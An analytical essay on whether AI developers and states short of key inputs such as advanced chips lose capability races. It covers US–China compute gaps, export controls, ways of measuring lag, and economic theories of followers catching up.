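# Whether AI developers and states that lack a key capability lose capability races

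## What a capability race is and what it means to lose one

A capability race is a contest in which two or more actors try to reach a level of technical ability first, or to stay ahead. The actors may be states, companies or both. American and Chinese AI developers have been in such a race for several years, and the two sides' results do not match their equipment.

Equipment here mainly means compute, the computing power that developers get from specialised chips and use to train, test and run AI models. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that at the end of 2025 five large American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies just over 5%. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the leading American laboratories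 have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. From that ratio alone, the institute would expect an American lead of about 13 months. Epoch AI found, however, that Chinese models had never led since 2023 but had trailed by only seven months on average, about half the lag the institute would expect.

Whether a contestant in that position should expect to lose depends on what exactly it lacks, and on what one means by losing.

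### Lacking an input and lacking a result

A key input is something a contestant needs in order to advance and cannot quickly buy, make or replace. AI data centres need a great deal of electricity, but it is hardly a key input for Chinese developers. China generates about twice as much as the United States, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Electricity might become a key input for American developers. One expert quoted in TIME considers energy the input on which the United States is least competitive.

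Chips are the clearest case on the Chinese side. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The American and Dutch governments have kept those machines from China since 2019, and since December 2024 American rules have also barred the sale to China of the fast memory that AI chips need, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk. These are export controls, rules by which a government forbids the supply of certain goods or services to foreign buyers or requires a licence for it. In October 2022 the United States extended them to AI chips above set limits on computing performance and on the speed at which chips exchange data, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls raise costs without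 creating absolute barriers, and that they affect a whole industry more than any single training run.

The definition depends heavily on the word "quickly". China makes AI chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the 2026 output of Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, at less than 4% of the compute produced by the American firm Nvidia. A contestant that could close such a gap in a few months would not lack a key input in any meaningful sense.

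Money and skilled people are inputs too. Private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A developer or state with money can usually buy the other inputs, though export controls are designed to block purchases of chips. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, but many of them work in America. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

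Even the size of the chip shortage depends on the measure. The ratio is 16 to 1 for the compute of the leading laboratories and about 50 to 1 for the AI computing power each country produces. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of 5 to 1 and adds that both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses. A country's total is therefore a poor guide to how much compute any one developer can put into a single model.

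A result in this race, as opposed to an input, is a model at the frontier, the highest level of capability that any contestant has shown so far. A contestant with more inputs can get worse results than one with fewer. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, though it rents part of it out. Yet in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) fitted a trend to each laboratory's scores on one popular index in July 2026, and Google came out behind the Chinese developers.

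A developer or state can also get something close to the result without most of the inputs. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using huge quantities of data. Running the model means using the finished numbers to answer requests, and each request takes more compute. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and run them, but usually doesn't release the training data or the code. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. People who download one don't have to train it, but running it can take more hardware than they have. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a configuration that calls for 64 or more AI chips to serve it.

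A shortage of chips may delay the follower's best model, and it limits how many copies of that model can work at once. A country with far fewer chips than its rival is therefore behind even if their models are equally good.

### Four senses of losing

People who warn against losing the AI race rarely say what would count as losing. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger American lead how large it would have to be, and got no clear answer. Yet policy is already based on the idea that the race can be lost. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, has argued that US companies can slow down for safety only by as much as their lead over Chinese companies allows.

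A contestant can lose a capability race in at least four ways. Another contestant might reach the capability first. The contestant might never reach it. It might reach the capability too late to matter, because the leader has already taken whatever benefit the capability offered. Or it might drop out because it has run out of money or no longer thinks the goal is worth the cost.

A developer can lose a race in one sense but not in others, as Chinese developers did with GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and by Epoch AI's measure no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, 14 months later. Chinese developers did not reach that level first, but they did reach it, and as a group they did not drop out.

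Whether Chinese developers arrived too late depends on what the prize was. If it was use, they probably did not. Tom's Hardware reports a count showing that in August 2026 Chinese developers had built seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes software developers' requests to hundreds of models. If the prize was income, they look much worse off. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. For a military prize, the answer could differ again. If a model is good at finding flaws in other people's software, a state that gets it six months after its rival may find that the rival has already repaired its own systems. The model would then be less useful for attack but just as useful for defence.

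What it means to lose also depends on whether the contestant is a company or a state. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry might stay unprofitable until 2030, with more than 1,100 language models in a price war. Many companies could drop out while China stayed in the race, perhaps with stronger companies left.

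### A gap in level and a gap in time

A follower can be behind in level or in time. The gap in level is the difference between the two contestants' abilities on some scale today, and the gap in time is the number of months by which the follower trails. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* gives both for GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Zhipu released in June 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 was about 17% better on an average of tests, and a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out about four months earlier.

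Gaps in level are easy to misread because most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have a maximum score. In October 2026 Mint reported that Chinese models trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. But DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's. The size of the gap also depends on the test. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the best Chinese model 47 points on another index and the best American one 65, a shortfall of 28%.

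The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round both problems. It is Epoch AI's single score for a model's capability, combined from many benchmarks, and it has no upper limit. As scaling01 explains, the method assumes that each model has one underlying capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply scores on it respond to capability. The expected score is then

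1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

which comes to 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together so that they reproduce the observed scores as closely as possible. On this scale GPT-4 stands at about 126 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The price of a single number is that it hides differences between fields: a model can be level with the leader in coding and well behind in mathematics.

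Such a scale can be used to convert a gap in capability into a gap in time. Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and calculates how long ago the best American model last scored at or below that level, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. This is a backward-looking lag, the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now, and it is what "lag" means here unless otherwise stated. A forward-looking lag is the time until the follower reaches today's frontier, which can only be forecast.

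Suppose the leader scores 150 today and has been gaining 2 points a month, while the follower scores 140. The leader scored 140 five months ago, so the follower is five months behind. The follower's time to reach 150 depends on how fast it improves from now on. In the table, the leader keeps gaining 2 points a month.

| Follower's gain per month | Backward-looking lag today | Forward-looking lag today | Backward-looking lag in a year |
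|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 months | 10 months | 11 months |
| 2 points | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 4 points | 5 months | 2.5 months | none: it passes the leader after 5 months |

The backward-looking lag is the gap in level divided by the leader's past speed, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's future speed. A follower with a lag of five months can be falling further behind or about to take the lead. A follower can also reach today's frontier without catching up. The fast follower in the last row reaches 150 after two and a half months, but by then the leader is at 155.

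The blogger scaling01 estimated a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3. For a forward-looking estimate, scaling01 extended trend lines to the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had launched in April 2026. This gave a lag of 8.6 months on Moonshot's own trend and 11 months on the trend for all Chinese models, counted from the April launch. Counted from K3's release in mid-July, the remaining wait was about five months on Moonshot's trend and nearly eight on the national one, so part of the apparent difference between the backward-looking and forward-looking estimates comes from the choice of starting date.

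The starting date is also a problem for backward-looking lags. By definition, the lag starts on the day the leader first had a capability, but outsiders usually know only the release date. American developers often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the measured American lead, though this is one writer's estimate.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in time stays the same. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI models can handle has been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, a follower seven months behind can handle tasks about 30% as long as the leader's. That means 18 minutes when the leader can handle an hour, and 30 hours when the leader can handle 100. People disagree about whether the second gap is more serious than the first.

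### Three views of the contest

One view is that the better-equipped side stays ahead. Anthropic, for example, argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but that limits on compute stop them from keeping up. Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with those laboratories and favours tighter controls on them. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also calls the shortage of compute a huge handicap, because it makes experiments harder to run.

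Others expect followers to catch up. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the rest work out what it did and copy it. It finds that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each new generation.

On the third view, using a technology widely matters more than leading in it. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to work across manufacturing, health care, research and government, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. A country with that aim could trail at the frontier for years without thinking it had lost.

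All three are consistent with the figures at the start of this section. Chips alone would predict a lag of about 13 months, but Epoch AI measured seven. Someone who emphasizes equipment will attribute the difference to help from the leader, such as rented American chips and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and will expect the lag to grow once the help stops. That may be happening, as the November report from Tom's Hardware suggests that tighter rules on chip rental and new defences against distillation could stretch the lag to as much as nine months. Someone who expects followers to catch up will reply that knowledge always leaks, and that a follower cut off from one source finds another.

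The two camps disagree partly about how much of the follower's progress depends on the leader, and partly about whether the follower can replace the missing input before the leader's advantage compounds. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison holds only as long as those developers have no independent means of progress. Those who prioritize wide use disagree with both camps about whether reaching the frontier first brings a lasting advantage.

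## The view that the better-equipped side stays ahead

The argument that the better-equipped side stays ahead has four premises. Compute largely determines who reaches the frontier. A developer or state cut off from compute cannot obtain or replace it in time. The leader can keep enough of its knowledge secret. Finally, the lead lasts long enough for the leader to use it, or even grows.

Supporters draw two conclusions from these premises and sometimes conflate them. The weaker conclusion is that the follower trails by a steady interval, and the stronger is that it falls further and further behind.

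### A steady lag or a growing one

A little arithmetic shows what each version needs. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, that the leader has R times as much of it as the follower, and that both increase theirs by a factor of g every year. Then

lag in years = log R / log g

If R and g stay the same, so does the lag. The Institute for Progress estimates 16 times the compute and a 13-month lead, which fit this formula if g is about 13. The table uses that value.

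| Leader's advantage in effective compute | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 3 months |
| 4.5 to 1 | 7 months |
| 11 to 1 | 11 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| 170 to 1 | 24 months |

Every doubling of the leader's advantage adds only about three months to its lead. The weak version therefore requires that compute matters and that the follower cannot narrow the ratio. It can hold even if every method leaks, because shared methods help both sides. The strong version normally requires the ratio to keep rising, either because the leader adds chips faster or because it finds better methods and keeps them secret. The lag would also grow if progress slowed for everyone. If growth slowed to fourfold a year, for example, an advantage of 16 to 1 would mean a lag of two years rather than about one.

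Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for the strong version through two scenarios. In the first, the US government has tightened its chip controls and acted against smuggling, distillation and the use of offshore data centres. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, so China gets the capabilities released that year only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI quickly at home and selling cheap systems abroad.

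Anthropic writes that it "may be possible to lock in" the longer lead, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. It also cites a study in which stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the formula above, that gives a lag of 11 months, just short of the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lag would require something more, and Anthropic argues that compute compounds, because a laboratory with more of it can run more experiments and find better methods, which let it do more with the same compute. Anthropic also cites an analysis in which Huawei's output, as a share of Nvidia's, halves between 2026 and 2027. That analysis covers new production, so the ratio between the two countries' total stocks would change more slowly.

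AI Futures Project holds a view closer to the weak version. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028 and never quite catches up, even though it steals American methods and finished models. The group has no models to sell and would prefer that both countries stop racing, but it wants much stricter enforcement of the chip controls.

### How far compute explains the frontier

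The best statistical evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimates how much of the variation in scores came from compute, from methods shared across the field, from the developer's own methods, and from features specific to the model.

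Ten times as much training compute raised a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by 0.79. A model like OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored about 85%, would therefore have scored about 71% if its developer had trained it on a tenth of the compute.

The best model's score rose from 30% at the start of the period to 85% at the end, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3, while the newer model's relatively inefficient use of compute subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier, and conclude that developers without good access to compute will probably fall behind there. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation.

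The study relies on outsiders' estimates of the compute used for the large closed models, although its main result held when the researchers left those models out. They also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they added ten of these, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale still mattered most. The study explains why the frontier moved over two years better than it explains why one developer trails another at a given time.

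Chinese developers largely agree about the importance of compute. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, a moderator asked Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and called that "already very optimistic", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He thought American compute might be 10 to 100 times greater. He said American laboratories could spend much of it on research for the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, on the same panel, thought the probability of a Chinese leader was "quite high", but he too named chip-making capacity as the main bottleneck.

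Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, went further when he spoke to investors in May. He attributed every visible difference between Chinese and American developers, including differences in talent, to compute. According to 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, he said DeepSeek could not train a model as large as the world's largest even if it spent all of its 50 billion yuan. EFE's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* adds that DeepSeek put itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. The formula gives 14 months for that ratio.

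The match is striking, but the source is a leaked transcript. Fortune (2026) noted that Bloomberg had not verified it, though an institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed it to the two Chinese reporters. Liang was also raising money at the time, and needing money for chips gave him a reason to say that chips were all he lacked. Lin's employer would also benefit from easier access to chips.

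A country with fewer chips can partly offset the gap by concentrating them in one project. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China has 15%. It supposes that China could gather 10% of the world's compute into a single national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%. America's 5-to-1 advantage as a country would then shrink to 2 to 1 or less between the two projects. The group accepts that China could catch up, or even lead, if it concentrated its chips better than America did.

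Lennart Heim's April 2025 commentary, *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, explains why a chip shortage may hardly show in a country's best model. Heim argues that a manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but can't make many products or supply a large market. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. A country short of chips can therefore give one important model the compute it needs, but the shortage still limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

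Heim worked at RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, and wanted America to keep its advantage. He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. By Epoch AI's measure they did not, so the shortage may have held back individual models more than he thought, though he had warned that this could happen as training runs grew. He estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with more electricity and harder engineering.

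If a developer with much less compute per project repeatedly produced the best model, that would count against the premise. A single good score would not be enough, because it might reflect a narrow test or a lucky release date. Google's weak results in July 2026, despite its compute, are mild evidence against it.

### Whether the follower can get round the shortage

Until late 2026, Chinese developers got around US chip controls fairly well. In the largest of several enforcement failures Heim describes, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a front company, enough to match the computing power of roughly a million Nvidia H100 chips. Remote access to chips abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will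 hit China’s AI industry hard*.

The American government has begun to close the larger of those two routes. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, has missed its expected November release. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company's major releases, now roughly six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all access to compute abroad. VOA is the US government's broadcaster, but it attributes the news of Zhipu's delay to Reuters.

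If China lost both its rented and its smuggled compute, which together make up about 45% of its supply, the American advantage would grow by a factor of about 1.8. In the simple model, this would add nearly three months to China's lag. That would be a one-time increase, and the lag would keep growing only if China's supply then grew more slowly than America's. The effect would vary by company. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, while smaller developers such as Moonshot must keep releasing new models to raise money.

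Replacing chips with something else looks harder than finding more of them. To test whether talent could replace them, AI Futures Project modelled a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, each as good as the best people alive. Research sped up only 25 times, because researchers need compute to try out their ideas. On that model, a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make little difference, though the result depends on the group's own assumptions about how tightly compute limits research. Qian similarly concludes that electricity helps China run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced ones it lacks. She also doubts that China has an advantage in data, since laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

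The remaining source is domestic chips, which AI Futures Project expects China to make in significant numbers in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if America enforces its controls strictly. The premise would fail if Zhipu and Moonshot lost their foreign compute and still fell no further behind for a year or two, or if a Chinese developer trained a model near the frontier entirely on Chinese chips. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for a report in Mint said DeepSeek tried Huawei's and other domestic chips for its flagship model in 2025, got unacceptable results and went back to Nvidia for some of the work. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, called 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

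### How much the leader can keep secret

Supporters of the view disagree most about secrecy. AI Futures Project thinks methods leak constantly through published papers, departing employees and conversations with the models. It believes this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Anthropic thinks leaders could keep much more to themselves if governments and companies acted against distillation, which it considers one of the two main reasons Chinese models have stayed close.

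Anthropic's position is hard to reconcile with the statistical evidence. If compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, a follower with few chips should not be able to get very near the frontier by borrowing methods. One possible explanation is that distillation transfers more than methods. A strong model's answers reflect the compute used to train it, so a follower who trains on them gets some of the benefit of that compute without buying the chips. If so, blocking distillation would increase the leader's advantage in effective compute even if every research method stayed public.

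Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, is often cited in support of the strong version. At the January conference he said that the gap with America "might still be widening". Mint's report linked the pessimism of leading Chinese researchers to a chip bottleneck. But in ChinaTalk's translation, Tang's reason is that most American models are still closed. He may have meant that Chinese developers cannot learn from closed models, which would support the premise about secrecy. Or he may only have meant that China's success with open models is a poor guide to the whole contest. He sounded more confident in June, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027 and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Tang runs a company that was listed on the stock market in January, so he has an interest in how both remarks are received.

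Others at the Chinese laboratories doubt that a lack of American secrets is holding them back. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports Liang's view that the main gap is in resources, not technical know-how. Yao said that once someone has shown a technique is possible, Chinese teams can usually work it out within months, though they are less willing to explore unproven ideas.

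American developers have recently made distillation harder, which will test whether Chinese models can keep pace without it. If they can, the leaders' secrets either leak by other routes or never gave them much of an advantage. The new limits on rented chips make the result harder to interpret, because either change could lengthen the lag. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the effects of the two changes should appear at different times. He expects the loss of distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and the loss of rented compute to delay the large training runs behind flagship releases.

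### Whether the lead lasts long enough

How long a lead has to last depends on what the leader wants to do with it. Some uses, such as repairing software before a rival can attack it, take only weeks. Anthropic reports that with access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Others take longer. A country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many AI workers, and Heim expects the economic benefit to build up over years.

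AI Futures Project thinks the outcome depends on when AI systems take over AI research. It expects this to happen in 2027 or 2028, when China will still be short of chips and a lead of a few months could be decisive. If it doesn't happen until the 2030s, the group says, China will be in a strong position. The group also thinks weak enforcement of the controls would let even the current lead shrink to almost nothing by 2030.

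Economists have formal models in which early leads persist, but commercial leads in AI have often been short. Liang told his investors that Anthropic had a first-mover advantage and would soon lose it. If Chinese developers kept matching new American capabilities before anyone had gained much from them, the American lead would be of little use. Qian quotes Amodei as wanting a lead "as large as possible", but that aim can't be tested because it doesn't specify how long a lead is enough. Anthropic's scenarios are easier to test because they are set in 2028. If Washington adopts the measures Anthropic asks for and Chinese developers are still well under a year behind by then, the strong version of this view will have failed.

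## The view that followers catch up

Most people who expect followers to catch up accept that the leader has more resources, but they think a follower has less work to do because it can skip most of the failures the leader goes through to find out what works. Economists have described several ways in which a follower gains on a leader, each of which works only under certain conditions.

### Borrowed methods and substitute institutions

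The best-known version of the argument comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he objected to Marx's idea that less developed countries follow the same path as industrial ones. He thought a backward country would often develop differently because it was backward. It could borrow many methods that other countries had already developed. Justin Yifu Lin explains in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages* (2016) that such a country could also adopt the newest methods without resistance from people who used the old ones.

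Gerschenkron also argued that latecomers found substitutes for what they lacked. Britain industrialised first and could rely largely on private markets. Germany was short of capital for industry, so large banks supplied it. Russia was further behind, and its state intervened directly. He argued that the further behind a country started, the more it favoured big factories, the more it held down its people's consumption and the more coercive its institutions were.

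The substitutes Gerschenkron described mostly replaced money and organisation. A bank or a ministry can direct savings into a new industry, but it can't supply a machine that only one foreign company knows how to build. Gerschenkron expected the most backward countries to depend most on borrowed technology, so his mechanism works only if foreign technology is available. It fits an AI developer that is short of funds better than one that is short of advanced chips.

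Followers have also caught up less often than the theory suggests. In his 2003 review, Albert Fishlow admired the book but objected that its theory had little place for failures and paid too little attention to who controls the intervening state. Most followers do fail to catch up. Lin finds that over 80% of countries have remained at or below half of American income per person, and that most poor countries fell further behind during the twentieth century.

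### What copying costs

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured the follower's advantage among companies in a study published in 1981. They asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about the cost and time of legally imitating 48 new products. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. The cost included everything from applied research to building the plant and starting to sell. Mansfield's *R&D and Innovation* (1984) summarises the results.

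Patents often gave only limited protection against imitation. For 23 of 33 products, a patent raised the cost of imitation by less than 20%. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented innovations within four years.

A saving of a third is useful, but it doesn't make up for a very large shortage of money. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget can't pay 65% of the leader's costs on every product, so it has to choose a few to copy. The ratio varied a good deal even among these 48 products, and it may be very different for AI models than for drugs or machine tools.

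The figure for time shows why copying alone rarely wins the lead. Suppose the leader takes 24 months to develop each product and starts the next one on the day it launches the last. A follower that starts copying on launch day needs about 17 months to catch up, then stays level for seven months until the leader launches again. Leaks and published research might let the follower start earlier and stay level for longer, but it still couldn't copy anything until the leader had worked it out.

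### The research a follower must do itself

A follower also has to understand what it is copying. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A firm's own research therefore produces new results and also helps the firm use other people's research.

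Cohen and Levinthal draw part of their case from psychology, citing an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. They also cite studies in which firms that did their own research made better use of outside information. Hiring a few experts may not be enough, because their colleagues need some of the same background to understand them.

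By their argument, a follower that keeps doing research can absorb a great deal, but one that neglects a field early on may later be unable to enter it because it can no longer judge or use what others discover. Some gaps therefore widen even when knowledge is freely available.

For AI developers, this means that catching up depends partly on equipment. Chinese laboratories do plenty of their own research, which may help explain why they reproduce proven techniques as quickly as Yao Shunyu of Tencent described. But they need compute to test their guesses, so a severe enough shortage would reduce their ability to copy as well as to invent.

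### How a follower can pass

Leapfrogging means that a follower passes the leader without first catching up by the same route. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models how this could happen even when everyone behaves sensibly.

At the start, Britain makes manufactured goods and America grows food. Workers become more productive at manufacturing by doing it, and what they learn stays in their own country. Britain's advantage therefore keeps growing, and ordinary progress locks in its lead. Then a new technology appears. With equal experience it is better than the old one, but British workers have long experience of the old technology and none of the new, so at first it would make them less productive. No British firm has a reason to switch. America has lower wages, and firms there can profit from the new technology if

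A₂(0) / A₁(K) > (1 − μ) / μ

Here A₂(0) is output per worker with the new technology before anyone has experience of it. A₁(K) is output per British worker with the old one, given Britain's accumulated production K. The share of spending on manufactured goods is μ, which the model sets above one half. If μ is 0.6, British wages are 1.5 times American wages, and the new technology is profitable in America once it is more than two-thirds as productive as the old one is in Britain. American workers then improve quickly with the new technology, while British workers have little left to learn about the old one, so America can eventually overtake Britain.

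Brezis and colleagues compare this with the eighteenth-century Dutch, who were rich from shipping, trade and banking and took little interest in cotton spinning, while the poorer English took it up. The English later also fell behind. British income per person was about 27% above the American level in 1870, but by 1950 American income per person was about 53% above the British level.

The model applies only if experience with the old technology helps little with the new one and knowledge stays within a country. The second condition is hard to reconcile with the other arguments for catching up. If knowledge travels easily, a follower can copy the leader quickly, but the leader can copy a follower's breakthrough just as quickly. A Chinese laboratory that found a way to train frontier models with far fewer chips would gain a lasting advantage only if it could keep the method secret or if American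 laboratories were slow to see its value. Low wages would also help the laboratory less than they helped the Americans in the model, because compute is a large part of the cost.

Keun Lee and Franco Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up Cycles and Changes in Industrial Leadership*, described three kinds of "window of opportunity" through which industrial leadership can pass to a latecomer: a new technology, a change in demand, and a change in government policy. In their account, leadership passes only if the latecomer is able to respond to the change and the leader responds badly or too late.

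Followers caught up in memory chips, where the lead passed from American companies to Japanese ones in the 1980s and to South Korea's Samsung in the early 1990s. Each new generation of chips required heavy investment in new production lines, which gave newcomers a chance to enter. Demand moved from large computers towards personal computers, whose makers cared more about price than exceptional durability. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan also helped Samsung by pushing up memory prices while the company was still establishing itself.

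Samsung entered the memory chip business in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron, and it bought much of its production equipment abroad. A Chinese chipmaker under export controls can't follow the same route, even when opportunities to catch up arise.

### Whether denial speeds up self-reliance

Some critics of export controls think that cutting a follower off makes it catch up sooner. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in May 2025 that the American controls had failed and had given Chinese companies the drive and government support to develop faster. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Gilad Abiri, 2025) says the controls cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in a single quarter.

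The argument is still plausible. A Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei, so Huawei gets neither the income nor the experience it needs to improve. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers. This fits the model of Brezis and colleagues, in which a country learns to make something only by making it.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University who opposes loosening AI safety rules for the sake of a race, also thinks the controls may have sped up Chinese innovation. He cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. But more patents don't necessarily mean better chips, and the study is evidence about Chinese self-reliance only if the affected firms were Chinese, which Abiri doesn't say. His other example is DeepSeek, which had to use weaker Nvidia chips and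 found more efficient ways to train its models. This is better evidence that a shortage encourages efficiency than that it produces a domestic chip industry.

The usual reply is that China wanted self-reliance anyway. Its government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. The current export controls came years later, so they can't have caused the policy. They may still have changed what companies did, since companies can keep buying foreign chips for years after their government calls for domestic ones.

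Nobody can observe how Huawei would have done without the controls, but four years after the chip rules, its output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. One reason may be that although the ban on foreign AI chips protects Chinese chipmakers from competition, the bans on lithography machines and fast memory deprive them of what they need to compete.

Even if denial helps Chinese chipmakers, it leaves Chinese AI developers with fewer or worse chips in the meantime. Protection also has a poor record more generally. After the Second World War, many governments sheltered domestic industries from foreign goods to build them up. Lin reports that these countries typically had a burst of investment-driven growth, then long stagnation and frequent crises. Lin uses this history to promote his own approach to development, but others share his judgment of protection. Denial may therefore speed up self-reliance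 over ten or fifteen years but do little to help a developer trying to release a frontier model next year.

### How quickly AI leads erode

Abiri also makes the broader claim that leads in AI last months rather than decades. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap on a mathematics test fell from 24.3 to 1.6.

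Abiri gives several reasons for thinking that followers catch up. Researchers change jobs and take their know-how with them, and developers release many models openly. Costs have also fallen fast. The price of running a model dropped from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in about two years. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 in 2022.

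Chatbot Arena's scores are ratings with an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage difference between two of them means little. With a top rating of 1,300, a 9.3% lead would mean that voters prefer the leader's answer about 67% of the time, and a 1.7% lead about 53% of the time, so the gap did narrow a great deal on that measure. MMLU has a maximum score, so gaps on it can shrink because the leaders have little room left to improve. The falling costs apply to abilities that the leaders already had, and the leaders also benefit from cheaper methods and have much larger budgets to spend on them.

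Later measurements only partly support the claim. Chinese models' lag shrank in the years after GPT-4. If the gap on Chatbot Arena had kept shrinking at the same pace, they would have drawn level around May 2025, but by Epoch AI's measure they have never led. The November report from Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could grow again.

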